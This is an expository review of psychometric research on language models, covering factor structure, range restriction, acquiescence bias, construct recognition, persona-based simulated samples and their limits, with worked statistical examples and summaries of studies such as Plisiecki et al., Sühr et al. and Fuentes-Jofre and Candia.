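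In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies judge moral violations. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 stood apart from all the others. Models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. Haslett and colleagues gave the revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. All 20 answered more like American participants than Chinese ones, and the company's country had no detectable effect on this.

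### When models differ too little

Most models score as left-libertarian on the PCT, so a sample of models covers much less of the political range than a sample of voters. This shrinks correlations even if the items relate to each other exactly as they do in people. The formula for restricted range gives the size of the effect:

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation among people, and u is the models' standard deviation on one of the two variables divided by people's. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter around the line in both groups. If ρ is 0.6 and u is 0.3, the correlation across models is 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22. A researcher needs about 160 independent models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, compared with about 20 for a correlation of 0.6.

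The correlation between two items falls further if the range restriction applies to the construct behind both, as it does with repeated runs of one model. For two items with loadings of 0.7, a spread on the construct 0.3 times that of humans cuts the correlation from 0.49 to 0.08. Researchers can recover some of this loss by asking each model each item many times and averaging the answers, which removes random error but not the peculiar effect of one wording on a model's answers.

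A single unusual model can have the opposite effect and create a correlation. In the French results that Levy Yeyati and colleagues published for five models, the economic and social coordinates correlate at 0.97, as if both axes measured the same thing. Without GPT-3.5, the correlation is 0.05. GPT-3.5 scored near the centre in French and the others scored far into the left-libertarian corner, so the 0.97 mostly reflects the gap between one old model and four newer ones. Five models are far too few for a factor analysis, but an outlier can dominate a sample of 26 too.

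A narrow political range also makes other differences between models more prominent. If models hardly differ in ideology but differ a lot in how readily they say they have feelings, the first factor will reflect that readiness.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

This seems to happen on psychological questionnaires. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 instruments to 50 models. Most of the instruments measure personality, emotion, thinking style or well-being. The set doesn't include the PCT or a left-right issue scale, but it does include the MFQ and two scales that political psychologists often use, Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation (a preference for hierarchy between social groups).

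Each request contained one item with its original instructions and answer scale, and the model had to reply with a number. In the main condition, the prompt didn't specify who the respondent was. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one score per model by extracting factors from the models' own answers, weighting the items by their loadings on the first factor, and summing the weighted answers. Where a questionnaire had at least as many items as models with complete answers, they used principal components instead. They then ran a principal component analysis on the table of 50 models by 45 scores.

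The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance, the second 12.0 per cent and the third 6.8 per cent. Chance can't account for the first figure, because random numbers in a table of this size would give a first component of about 8 or 9 per cent. Even if the 50 related models counted as only 20 independent ones, random numbers would give about 14 per cent.

Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the component at more than 0.50 in absolute value, and the median was 0.73. The correlation was 0.95 for a questionnaire on empathy and 0.93 for one on difficulties in controlling emotions. These two scores must therefore correlate with each other at 0.76 or more in absolute value. Empathy and poor emotional control are different constructs, so this is a serious failure of discriminant validity.

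### What the component reflects

To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues first examined the wording of 1,324 items. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about bodily symptoms and distress, such as dizziness, trembling and grief. Items at the other end had wording closer to words about organisations and hospitality. Wording predicted only about 7 per cent of the variation between items, so other explanations remained possible.

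They also told the models to answer as a typical human. If models differ mainly in whether they attribute experiences to themselves, this instruction should make their answers more similar, because a model can describe a typical person's inner life without claiming to have one. Answers became much more similar on some items. For "How I dress is important to me", the variance between models was 12.6 times as high under the neutral prompt as under the human one, and items about inner speech and empathy had similar ratios. A score that gave more weight to items with high ratios correlated at 0.86 with scores on the component. However, both scores use the same neutral-prompt answers, which accounts for some of this correlation.

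As a more independent check, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Of these items, 289 had enough model answers to analyse. The table shows how each rating relates to an item's correlation with the component, first alone and then in a regression with all six ratings.

| Property of the item | Correlation alone | Coefficient with all six |
| --- | --- | --- |
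| Describes inner life | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Describes observable behaviour | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| States a belief about other people or the world | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Depends on human circumstances | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Describes something pleasant | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| Makes the respondent look good | −0.39 | −0.41 |

In the regression, only inner life and social desirability had intervals that excluded zero. A model that scores high on the component is therefore more likely to endorse statements about inner experience and less likely to choose flattering answers.

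The six ratings together explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in how items relate to the component. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that this percentage applies to differences between items, not to how much of the difference between models these properties explain. The raters hardly agreed on which items depend on human circumstances, so the regression controls poorly for that property. The analyses were exploratory, with no correction for multiple tests.

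Nobody yet knows where the component comes from. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect post-training, since companies may reward agreeable answers and discourage models from presenting themselves as human. But models from the same company can have very different scores. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. These gaps show that the component reflects more than differences between companies, and they make it doubtful that companies deliberately aim for a particular score.

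The models' positions also depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked models to answer as themselves, using whatever in a language model corresponds to the human experience, a similar dimension still appeared, with the first component explaining 41.3 per cent of the variance. But the ranking of models on the score weighted towards high-ratio items correlated at only 0.48 with their ranking under the neutral prompt.

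The study scores each questionnaire by its first factor, the direction in which models differ most, and this probably makes the common component larger. If that direction is a habit of responding, the score measures the habit and leaves out the narrower traits. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that they dropped the other dimensions to keep the analysis simple. Conventional scores, which reverse some items and average over fixed subscales, might have less in common.

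### How this could affect a political score

Readers could easily mistake a response habit of this kind for a moral or political position. One of the MFQ's loyalty items is "I am proud of my country's history". A model that won't claim to feel pride will disagree and get a lower loyalty score, which they will take as a sign of liberalism. The MFQ-2 is more vulnerable to this problem because it asks respondents to rate how well every statement describes them. Most PCT propositions are about society and the economy, so a model can agree with them without claiming any experience.

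The human ratings seem to support this distinction, since whether an item stated a belief about the world was almost unrelated to its correlation with the component. But the relationship would also be near zero if some belief items had strong positive correlations with the component and others had strong negative ones, because these would cancel out. Social desirability could also affect political items, particularly on scales of prejudice or authoritarianism, where one answer is usually much more respectable.

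In their paper, Plisiecki and colleagues report correlations only for questionnaires that follow the component closely, and none of these is political. The full list is in the project's online repository. Judging from the overall figures, the MFQ and the scales of authoritarianism and social dominance could follow the component closely or not, because 13 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with it at 0.50 or less.

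### A scale about nothing

The paper reports how many factors each questionnaire produced on its own. It uses parallel analysis to choose the number, comparing the factors in the data with those that appear in random data of the same size.

| Scale | Items | Factors | Variance explained by the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 32 | 2 | 23.5% |
| Right-Wing Authoritarianism | 22 | 3 | 19.7% |
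| Social Dominance Orientation | 16 | 1 | 33.8% |
| Gavagai | 8 | 2 | 27.9% |

In 2017, the psychometrician Andrew Maul gave people survey items he had deliberately made impossible to interpret, including statements about "gavagai", a nonsense word that the philosopher W. V. Quine invented for an argument about translation. The results of the usual checks, such as reliability coefficients and factor analysis, still looked favourable.

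People can produce such results without having any attitude to gavagai. Suppose one statement says that a person's gavagai is fixed and another says that nobody can change their gavagai. A respondent who guesses "agree" on the first will probably agree with the second, because the two mean much the same whatever gavagai is. A respondent who guesses "disagree" will be just as consistent. The items then correlate across respondents, and factor analysis finds a factor.

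Language models can also give systematically related answers to meaningless statements. Two factors from the Gavagai items passed a check against random data. If some of the statements affirm what others deny, differences in how readily the models agree could be enough to produce two factors. The first Gavagai factor also explained a larger share of the variance than the first factor of the MFQ or of the authoritarianism scale, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison favours short scales. The largest component of eight unrelated items would explain roughly a quarter of the variance across 50 models by chance.

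Factors in models' answers to an ideology scale don't show that the models have an ideology. As a baseline, a researcher could give the models a nonsense version of a left-right scale, with invented words in place of the political terms but the same item length, sentence structure and direction. Only factor structure that disappears with the invented words would need a political explanation.

The other rows don't clearly match the human theories either. The current Social Dominance Orientation scale is meant to separate support for open domination from opposition to equality, but one factor was enough to describe the models' responses. Restricted range may explain this, since the models are so similar to one another and two related dimensions are hard to tell apart when respondents vary little on both.

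### Recognising what an item measures

Real questionnaire items contain more information than gavagai statements, because their wording often reveals the construct. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether models can identify the construct from the wording. They used two questionnaires on basic values, such as benevolence and power, and two on the Big Five personality traits. They gave a model an item and the definition of a construct, and asked whether the item measured that construct.

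Song and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of true matches that the model found with the share of its claimed matches that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The average over seven models ranged from 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the questionnaire, but was only 0.09 for possible replies to everyday requests, which earlier raters had linked to the same values and traits. It is harder to tell what is being measured by advice about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend than by an item that mentions a "forgiving nature", which obviously concerns agreeableness.

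The models' questionnaire answers also clustered by construct. Within a single model, an item's construct explained on average 53 per cent of the variance between items on the longer values questionnaire and 49 per cent on the longer personality questionnaire, compared with 23 and 9 per cent expected from random groupings. Song and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the everyday replies. The probabilities of replies linked to the same value or trait were no more alike than those of randomly grouped replies.

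This could be because the replies are a poor measure of values, although when people rated how close the same replies came to their own thinking, the ratings did cluster by value, if weakly (8 per cent of the variance, against 2 per cent for random groupings). Reply length could also be a problem, because longer replies are automatically less probable, which adds variation unrelated to values. Correcting for length didn't remove the gap that Song and colleagues found between the two methods' rankings of constructs, but those rankings don't measure clustering.

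To test whether recognition causes the clustering, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make the constructs less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variance explained by the construct fell from 49 to 24 per cent on the personality items, with a drop in all eight models. On the values items it fell from 53 to 43 per cent, with a drop in only five models. The rewriting hid the values less well (the models' F1 on these items fell only from 0.70 to 0.63), which may explain the weaker effect.

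Post-training may strengthen the tendency. In four pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, tuning raised the share from 42 to 61 per cent on the original values items but left it at about 45 per cent on the rewritten ones. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the personality items showed no consistent pattern.

### From recognition to a clean factor structure

Song and colleagues analysed items within single models, but the same behaviour could create factors across models. Suppose each model identifies ten items as measuring economic equality and answers all ten with roughly the same level of support for it, and that this level differs between models. If the level has a variance of 0.3 across models and variation between items within a model adds another 0.3, any two of the ten items correlate at 0.5. If a model's level of support for one construct is independent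 of its level for another, items from different constructs don't correlate.

With enough models, a confirmatory factor analysis of such data would fit almost perfectly, with one factor per construct and loadings of about 0.71, the result scale designers hope for in people. The fit can't show whether each model has an economic outlook that affects what it writes about taxes or just responds the same way to a familiar kind of statement. Favouring everything recognisably egalitarian might count as an ideology if the word only means a stable pattern of responses, but the pattern would still have to hold when the wording no longer reveals the construct.

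Song and colleagues didn't test any political statements, but these could be especially easy to recognise. A model may identify a PCT proposition as left-wing or right-wing without distinguishing economic from social issues. If models differ in how favourably they respond to anything that sounds left-wing, the economic and social items will form a single factor. This would look like the strong link between economic and social views among Americans, even if each model's views on taxes and abortion were otherwise unconnected. Rewriting the propositions as Song and colleagues rewrote their items would test whether this happens.

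Even a close match with the human factor structure would be weak evidence, because much of that structure can be predicted from the items' text. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan used a language model to predict how people's answers would correlate. For new items, the predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between items and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. In *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025) suggest that similar wording also shapes the data researchers collect from people. If so, a model and a sample of voters could show the same factors partly because both are responding to the same wording.

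However, a model that knows the text won't necessarily reproduce the human factor structure. Münker's *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* examined six models, and none recovered the four constructs of a questionnaire on styles of humour.

### Individualizing and binding foundations across models

The MFQ offers a clearer prediction than most scales, since the Norwegian answers formed an individualizing and a binding cluster.

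The closest comparison across models uses a related instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each of its 116 short scenes shows someone breaking a moral or social norm, such as a girl who defies her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew. Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is from 0 to 4. The vignettes concern other people's actions, so a model can answer without describing feelings of its own. The component that Plisiecki and colleagues found should therefore matter less here.

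Kirgis averaged each model's ratings by foundation and calculated rank correlations between the foundations. The strongest correlations were among loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity), which matches the binding half of the human pattern. The individualizing half didn't appear, because care and fairness weren't strongly correlated, while care correlated strongly with both sanctity and authority. Kirgis suggests that all the companies are especially concerned with preventing toxic output, whatever other values their models express.

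Some models may also rate every violation more severely than others do. This would raise all the correlations, including those between care and the binding foundations, and Kirgis's averages don't correct for it. General severity can't be the whole explanation, because loyalty and fairness were only weakly related. Some of the pattern may also be chance, since with 21 models a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.77, even if the models are independent.

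Plisiecki and colleagues found two factors on the MFQ, which matches the number of human clusters, but two factors could also reflect the questionnaire's two formats, relevance ratings and agreement. Researchers could decide between these explanations by checking whether the care and fairness items from both halves load together, though fifty models are barely enough for this with 32 items. The MFQ-2 comparison by Haslett and colleagues can't settle the question either, because it compares profiles of answers and doesn't test how the items correlate.

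The models' average profile on the vignettes was liberal. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than a national sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest difference was on loyalty. Kirgis suspects that many loyalty scenes set loyalty against honesty, which companies train their models to value. If that is right, the low loyalty ratings partly measure honesty, and the vignettes measure loyalty differently in models than in people.

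## Factor structure when one model simulates many respondents

A researcher who needs more respondents than there are models can quickly generate as many sets of answers as needed from one model. These sets differ only because of the descriptions the researcher put in the prompt or random sampling, so any factors in the answers will describe those differences. The strictest studies of this kind used personality inventories. Studies with political questions are newer, and most use policy items rather than an established ideology scale.

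### How researchers build and test a simulated sample

The procedure has five steps.

1. The researcher decides what will make the simulated respondents differ. With persona prompting, each one gets a short description, such as an age, a job and a few habits. With repeated sampling, the prompt stays the same and only the random draw changes.
2. The model answers every item for every respondent, either in a fresh conversation each time or in one long conversation where earlier answers remain visible.
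3. The answers go into a table with one row per simulated respondent and one column per item. Items that every respondent answered identically have to be dropped, because they can't correlate with anything.
4. The researcher runs an exploratory factor analysis on this table and on a human sample, and compares the loadings.
5. A confirmatory analysis tests the published structure in each group separately. If it fits in both, the researcher can go on to test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal, which are the metric and scalar levels of measurement invariance.

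Answers from one model aren't independent, so a large number of rows of data can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each of 25 models every item 30 times but weighted the rows so that each model counted as one respondent in the factor analysis.

### How the choice of personas affects the result

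Suppose a researcher writes 200 political personas. Half are left-wing on economics and half right-wing, half are socially liberal and half socially conservative, and the model plays them all perfectly. If a share p of the personas are either left-wing and liberal or right-wing and conservative, economic and social conservatism will correlate at 2p − 1. With p at 85 per cent, the correlation is 0.70, which is what Ibrahim and colleagues found among Americans. With p at 50 per cent, it is zero, close to the correlation in their median country. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the researcher's list of personas.

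A balanced list doesn't fully solve this, because some personas are harder to elicit from models than others. On the Political Compass Test (PCT), Debevc and colleagues had the most trouble eliciting an authoritarian-left persona. In an extreme case, if a researcher uses equal numbers of personas for the four corners of the chart and the model answers every authoritarian-left one as a left-libertarian, the two axes will correlate at 0.58, even though they were uncorrelated in the design.

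Some researchers base personas on the profiles of real survey respondents instead of inventing them, but a profile leaves out most of what makes people differ. If age, sex and party explain 20 per cent of the variance in people's answers to a question, and a model always gives its best guess for each profile, its answers will have only a fifth of the human variance, even if it makes no mistakes about any group.

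### Agreeing with opposite statements

In the first experiment of *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits without assigning them personas. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the inventory online.

The paper's measure of acquiescence, called agree bias, is the average score on the regular items minus the average on the reverse-keyed items after their scores are reversed. A consistent respondent gets about zero, and a program that always chooses "agree" gets 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. The two higher values would be very rare in people (p < 0.005). GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of people, which is suggestive but not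 statistically significant.

The figure of 1.5 scale points is the difference between average scores on regular and reversed items, so it is twice the shift in a typical answer. If a model's raw answers average t on regular items and f on reversed ones, its agree bias is t + f − 6. A bias of 1.5 therefore means the two averages have a midpoint of 3.75 instead of 3, so a typical answer is 0.75 points too agreeable.

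Such a shift toward agreement largely cancels out of the average on a balanced scale. Agreement mostly counts in one direction on the PCT's social axis, so a bias of the same relative size would move that coordinate by roughly 1.6 points but barely change the economic one. This estimate assumes that models are as prone to agree with political statements as with statements about personality. Sühr and colleagues didn't test that, and their models date from 2023.

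The study has appeared in several versions, which count as a single piece of evidence. Some later papers cite the 2023 preprint under Dorner's name, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) is the version published in conference proceedings.

### A healthy alpha without five traits

For the second experiment, Sühr and colleagues used the BFI-2, an inventory with 12 items for each of the Big Five traits. They created 100 respondents from short persona descriptions, such as one of a vegan who practises yoga daily, works in marketing and meditates a lot. They set the GPT models' temperature to zero, so when they asked each item in a separate conversation, a model's answers to the same item could differ between respondents only because the personas differed.

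When people take the BFI-2, the 12 items for each trait load strongly on one component and weakly on the other four, with opposite signs for regular and reversed items. None of the models produced this five-component pattern, either with separate conversations or with one long conversation per persona. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between regular and reversed items.

They also tried to create variation without personas. Repeating the questionnaire didn't work, because most answers stayed the same even at higher temperatures. They then fixed the answer to the first item at different points on the scale and let the model answer the rest. Llama 2's answers then formed two components, but the other models' answers still showed no blocks.

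The table gives the results for personas with separate conversations. Alpha and the first CFI are averages over the five traits, each tested separately.

| | Alpha | CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits | RMSEA, all five traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

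Llama 2's alpha is almost as high as people's, although a one-factor model fits its answers badly. This can happen because alpha depends on the average correlation between items, not on how those correlations are arranged. If 12 items fall into two groups of six, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and zero between them, the scale measures two unrelated things, yet its alpha is 0.85. A study that gives a model a left-right questionnaire and reports only alpha could easily miss that a single factor fits the answers badly.

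The human figures also miss Sühr and colleagues' cutoffs, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, so poor fit alone doesn't distinguish models from people. GPT-4 is close to the human value on single traits. The five-trait comparison is less exact because the human figures in those columns come from the 50-item inventory. A hundred rows is also a small sample for 60 items, and a human sample of that size would probably fit worse than a large one.

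One of the paper's other comparisons may be unfair to the models. When Sühr and colleagues split each trait into three facets, GPT-4's CFI fell from 0.74 to 0.50, while the human value rose from 0.79 to 0.90. But a one-factor model is a special case of one with three correlated facets, so adding facets should rarely worsen the fit that much. The drop must come from their decision to fix the correlations between facets at zero. They took the human figures from an earlier study, which probably let the facets correlate.

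The missing blocks are therefore the stronger evidence. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models, but they did not formally compare loadings or intercepts. That comparison requires the factor model to fit acceptably in each group first, and it did not do so for any language model's answers.

### Repeated answers without personas

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated each of three OpenAI models as a population, without using personas. They asked the models to complete two questionnaires 401 times, at temperatures chosen at random between 0 and 1, and compared the responses with those of 365 people from a representative British sample. The questionnaires were the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such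 as sadistic cruelty.

Most of the planned analyses failed. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items all 401 times, so its data could not be analysed. The answers of the other two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to the dark-trait items had too little in common for factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis of GPT-3.5 produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and the analysis of GPT-4 did not converge. The fit for the human data was mediocre (CFI = 0.75).

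In the exploratory analysis, the items mostly grouped as expected in theory for the human respondents, with one extra factor. The models' factors mixed items from unrelated traits. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. One likely reason is that the runs differed mainly in acquiescence, which groups items by the direction of their wording. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure.

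They also looked at what a researcher would have concluded from the total scores. People who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on the dark traits.

| Correlation of honesty-humility with | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
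| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 |

GPT-4's correlations have the expected sign, but they are almost the same for all four dark traits, as are GPT-3.5's, while the human ones vary. This suggests that something common to all the items, such as a run's general tendency to agree or to pick flattering answers, produces the models' correlations. A study that checked only the signs might have called the questionnaires valid for GPT-4.

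However, the design can't show that the traits are absent, because factor analysis will find no factor for a position that hardly changes between runs, even if the model really holds it. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that even within a single individual, honesty should still relate to the dark traits as theory predicts. That doesn't follow, because a correlation between people needn't hold within one person.

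### Why another team reached the opposite conclusion

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied persona prompting to 18 models and found that some gave reliable and valid personality scores. Results were better for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. The study used the same collection of personas as Sühr and colleagues, so the personas are unlikely to be the main reason the two studies disagree.

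Part of the difference in alpha comes from the length of the questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues used a 300-item inventory with 60 items per trait, while the BFI-2 has 12 per trait. By the Spearman-Brown formula, GPT-3.5's alpha of 0.70 on a 12-item scale would rise to 5 × 0.70 / (1 + 4 × 0.70) = 0.92 with 60 items of the same quality.

Another difference is that Serapio-García and colleagues got their high reliabilities from Google's PaLM models, which Sühr and colleagues didn't test. Sühr and colleagues accept that PaLM may be better at simulating a range of human personalities, and that the longer inventory may have a better factor structure in models.

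The two teams also applied different standards. As Peereboom and colleagues point out, Serapio-García and colleagues judged validity from the correlations between total scores. If a persona is described as outgoing, the model will probably choose sociable answers on two different extraversion scales, and the totals will correlate across personas. This correlation is convergent evidence that the model follows the description, but it doesn't require the items of either questionnaire to form five separate factors. The totals can therefore pass this test while the loadings fail the stricter test of factor structure.

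A model's Political Compass Test (PCT) coordinates move when it plays people with different politics. This supports using an ideology scale to check whether a model follows a political persona, but claims about the structure of the model's answers need an item-level test.

### Comparing loadings with chance

Researchers often need a number for how similar two sets of loadings are. The usual one is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

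φ = Σ λᵢμᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μᵢ²)

Here λᵢ is the loading of item i in one group and μᵢ its loading in the other. Identical patterns give φ = 1, and Contreras treats 0.95 or more as equivalence. But φ can be high even when the two sets of loadings are unrelated. If all the loadings on a factor are positive, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, randomly shuffling one group's items still gives a φ of about 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90.

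Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared each φ with a chance baseline. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, taken from a survey of 263, and had each model answer four questionnaires about work as each employee. They shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times and checked how often the shuffled loadings matched the human loadings as well as the real ones did.

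| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest φ, but work performance is much better evidence that models reproduce the human structure. The seven missing models on work performance had no usable factor solution, and the last two rows each count two such models as failures. The questionnaires aren't about politics, but φ can be high by chance on any scale whose items mostly load in the same direction. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), where a respondent can rate nearly everything as important, a φ of 0.85 could be close to what chance produces.

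Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found that different subscales looked too similar in the models' answers. They divided the average correlation between items on two different subscales by the average correlation between items on the same one. A ratio above 0.85 suggests that respondents don't distinguish the two subscales. On average, 67 per cent of subscale pairs exceeded 0.85 in the models' answers, compared with 33 per cent in people's.

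Interpreting the ratio also requires a human baseline. The ratio is nearly the same as a correlation corrected for unreliability, and in the Norwegian data for the MFQ-30, the corrected correlations for four of the ten pairs of foundations are above 0.85. If a model's answers merged only those four pairs, they would be no worse than the Norwegians' on this measure. If they also merged care with loyalty, they would show the excessive coherence that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe. On a political scale, the same tendency could merge separate economic and social opinions into one left-right dimension.

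### Moral foundations under political personas

In an early study of this kind, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues gave the MFQ to GPT-3 and PaLM in 2023. Both models have long since been replaced. The team told GPT-3 that it was politically liberal, moderate or conservative, and compared its foundation scores with published averages for people with those views. The instructions changed the scores, and the team also found prompts that raised the model's score on a particular foundation.

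Average scores provide little evidence about factor structure, even if they match well. Three personas give only three data points for each foundation. If the moderate persona's score is halfway between the other two on every foundation, every pair of foundations will correlate at exactly 1 or −1.

The correlations can also have the wrong sign. American liberals tend to score higher on care and lower on loyalty than conservatives do, so a model that portrays them correctly will produce a strong negative correlation between care and loyalty across political personas. Among the individual Norwegians, the correlation was 0.37. Both patterns can be true of people, because party averages leave out the differences between people who share their politics. A study that varies only political labels can't recover those differences.

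Steering one foundation at a time is a better test of structure. In the Norwegian data, loyalty was about twice as strongly related to the other binding foundations as to care and fairness. If a researcher tells a model that loyalty matters to it and the other binding foundations rise about twice as much as care and fairness, the model is reproducing the human pattern. If only the loyalty items change, the model may just be following the instruction literally. If all five foundations rise equally, the prompt has probably changed how the model uses the scale.

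The closest large-scale evidence comes from questions about work. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one field in a profile, for example from non-manager to manager, and had the models answer again. The answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other employees, and nearly always in the same direction. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06, and the human sample showed no significant gender differences. Models can therefore reproduce how a group differs from others across a dozen scales while failing to keep the scales as distinct as people do. Whether they can do this for moral foundations would have to be tested separately.

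### Predicting which attitudes go together

The MFQ covers few of the connections that make up an ideology. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) gave 376 Americans 64 agree-disagree statements on a wide range of topics, adapted from Pew Research Center survey questions. Some opinions on quite different subjects were strongly related. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (r = 0.58).

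Ma and Powell then asked GPT-4o to predict these connections. Each prompt gave one person's answer to one statement and asked for that person's likely answer to another. Covering every pair of statements and all five possible answers took 20,160 prompts. For each pair, they correlated the answer in the prompt with the predicted one.

The predicted correlations tracked the human ones well (r = 0.77). To test whether similar wording explained this, Ma and Powell repeated the analysis with only those pairs that a separate language model rated as dissimilar in meaning, and the correlation was still 0.72. GPT-4o did tend to overestimate the connection between statements that sound alike but are weakly related in people.

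Human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76 and clustered in the middle, while many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1. The method exaggerates how ideological people appear in GPT-4o's predictions, because each of its correlations rests on five predictions, one for each possible answer, with almost no randomness. If GPT-4o predicts 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the answer in the prompt goes from 1 to 5, the correlation is 0.87, even though the prediction moves by only one point. People who give the same answer to one statement differ widely on another, and that scatter lowers human correlations. The ranking of GPT-4o's correlations is therefore more informative than their size.

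The result shows that a model can represent fairly accurately which opinions tend to go together among Americans. GPT-4o could use that representation to simulate a consistent conservative and a consistent liberal without leaning either way by default.

### Simulated voters in Chile, France and Brazil

Predicting one opinion from another is easier than reproducing a whole electorate. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used real choices that 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil made between pairs of policy proposals. For each person, they took 20 choices and gave the same pairs to models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, along with the person's age, sex and left-right self-placement.

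The researchers used the choices to estimate a two-dimensional map of participants and proposals. People who choose alike end up close together on the map, so it serves a similar purpose to a factor analysis of a questionnaire. The researchers aligned the simulated and human maps by matching the proposals, then compared how widely the participants spread out on each.

The variance among simulated participants was between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the human variance in the main comparisons. Even at the highest figure, their standard deviation was only about a third of the human one. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia refitted the maps from different starting points to check that this wasn't an artifact of the estimation, and the simulated participants were less varied than the human ones in all 270 refits.

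Some of this compression is unavoidable because the models were given only each person's age, sex and self-placement. At a temperature of zero, two people who match on all three get the same answer to the same question. But the models' guesses were also poor. For the last two choices of each Chilean participant, they picked the same proposal as the person 53 to 61 per cent of the time, while always picking the generally more popular proposal matched 68 per cent of the time.

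Political orientation was also far easier to predict for simulated people than for real ones. For one Qwen model, a classifier using basic demographics and positions on the map told left-wing from right-wing participants with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for the real Chileans. When the researchers removed self-placement from the prompt, accuracy for all the models fell below what the classifier would get by always guessing the larger group. The left-right dimension in the simulated answers therefore came from the self-placement in the prompt.

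Its direction depended on whether the prompt explained the self-placement scale. At first the prompt gave self-placement as a bare number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then added a few words explaining that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right, and reran the same Qwen model. They measured how much more the left liked each proposal than the right did, and correlated these differences between real and simulated participants.

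| | Number only | With the ends labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chile | −0.44 | 0.41 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Brazil | 0.41 | 0.77 |

On the Chilean proposals that divided left from right, the simulated left and right had tended to take each other's positions, and adding one phrase reversed this. The same phrase reduced the variance among simulated Chileans from 6.2 to 1.6 per cent of the human value. With the phrase added, differences between left and right were about 2.7 times as large as in people.

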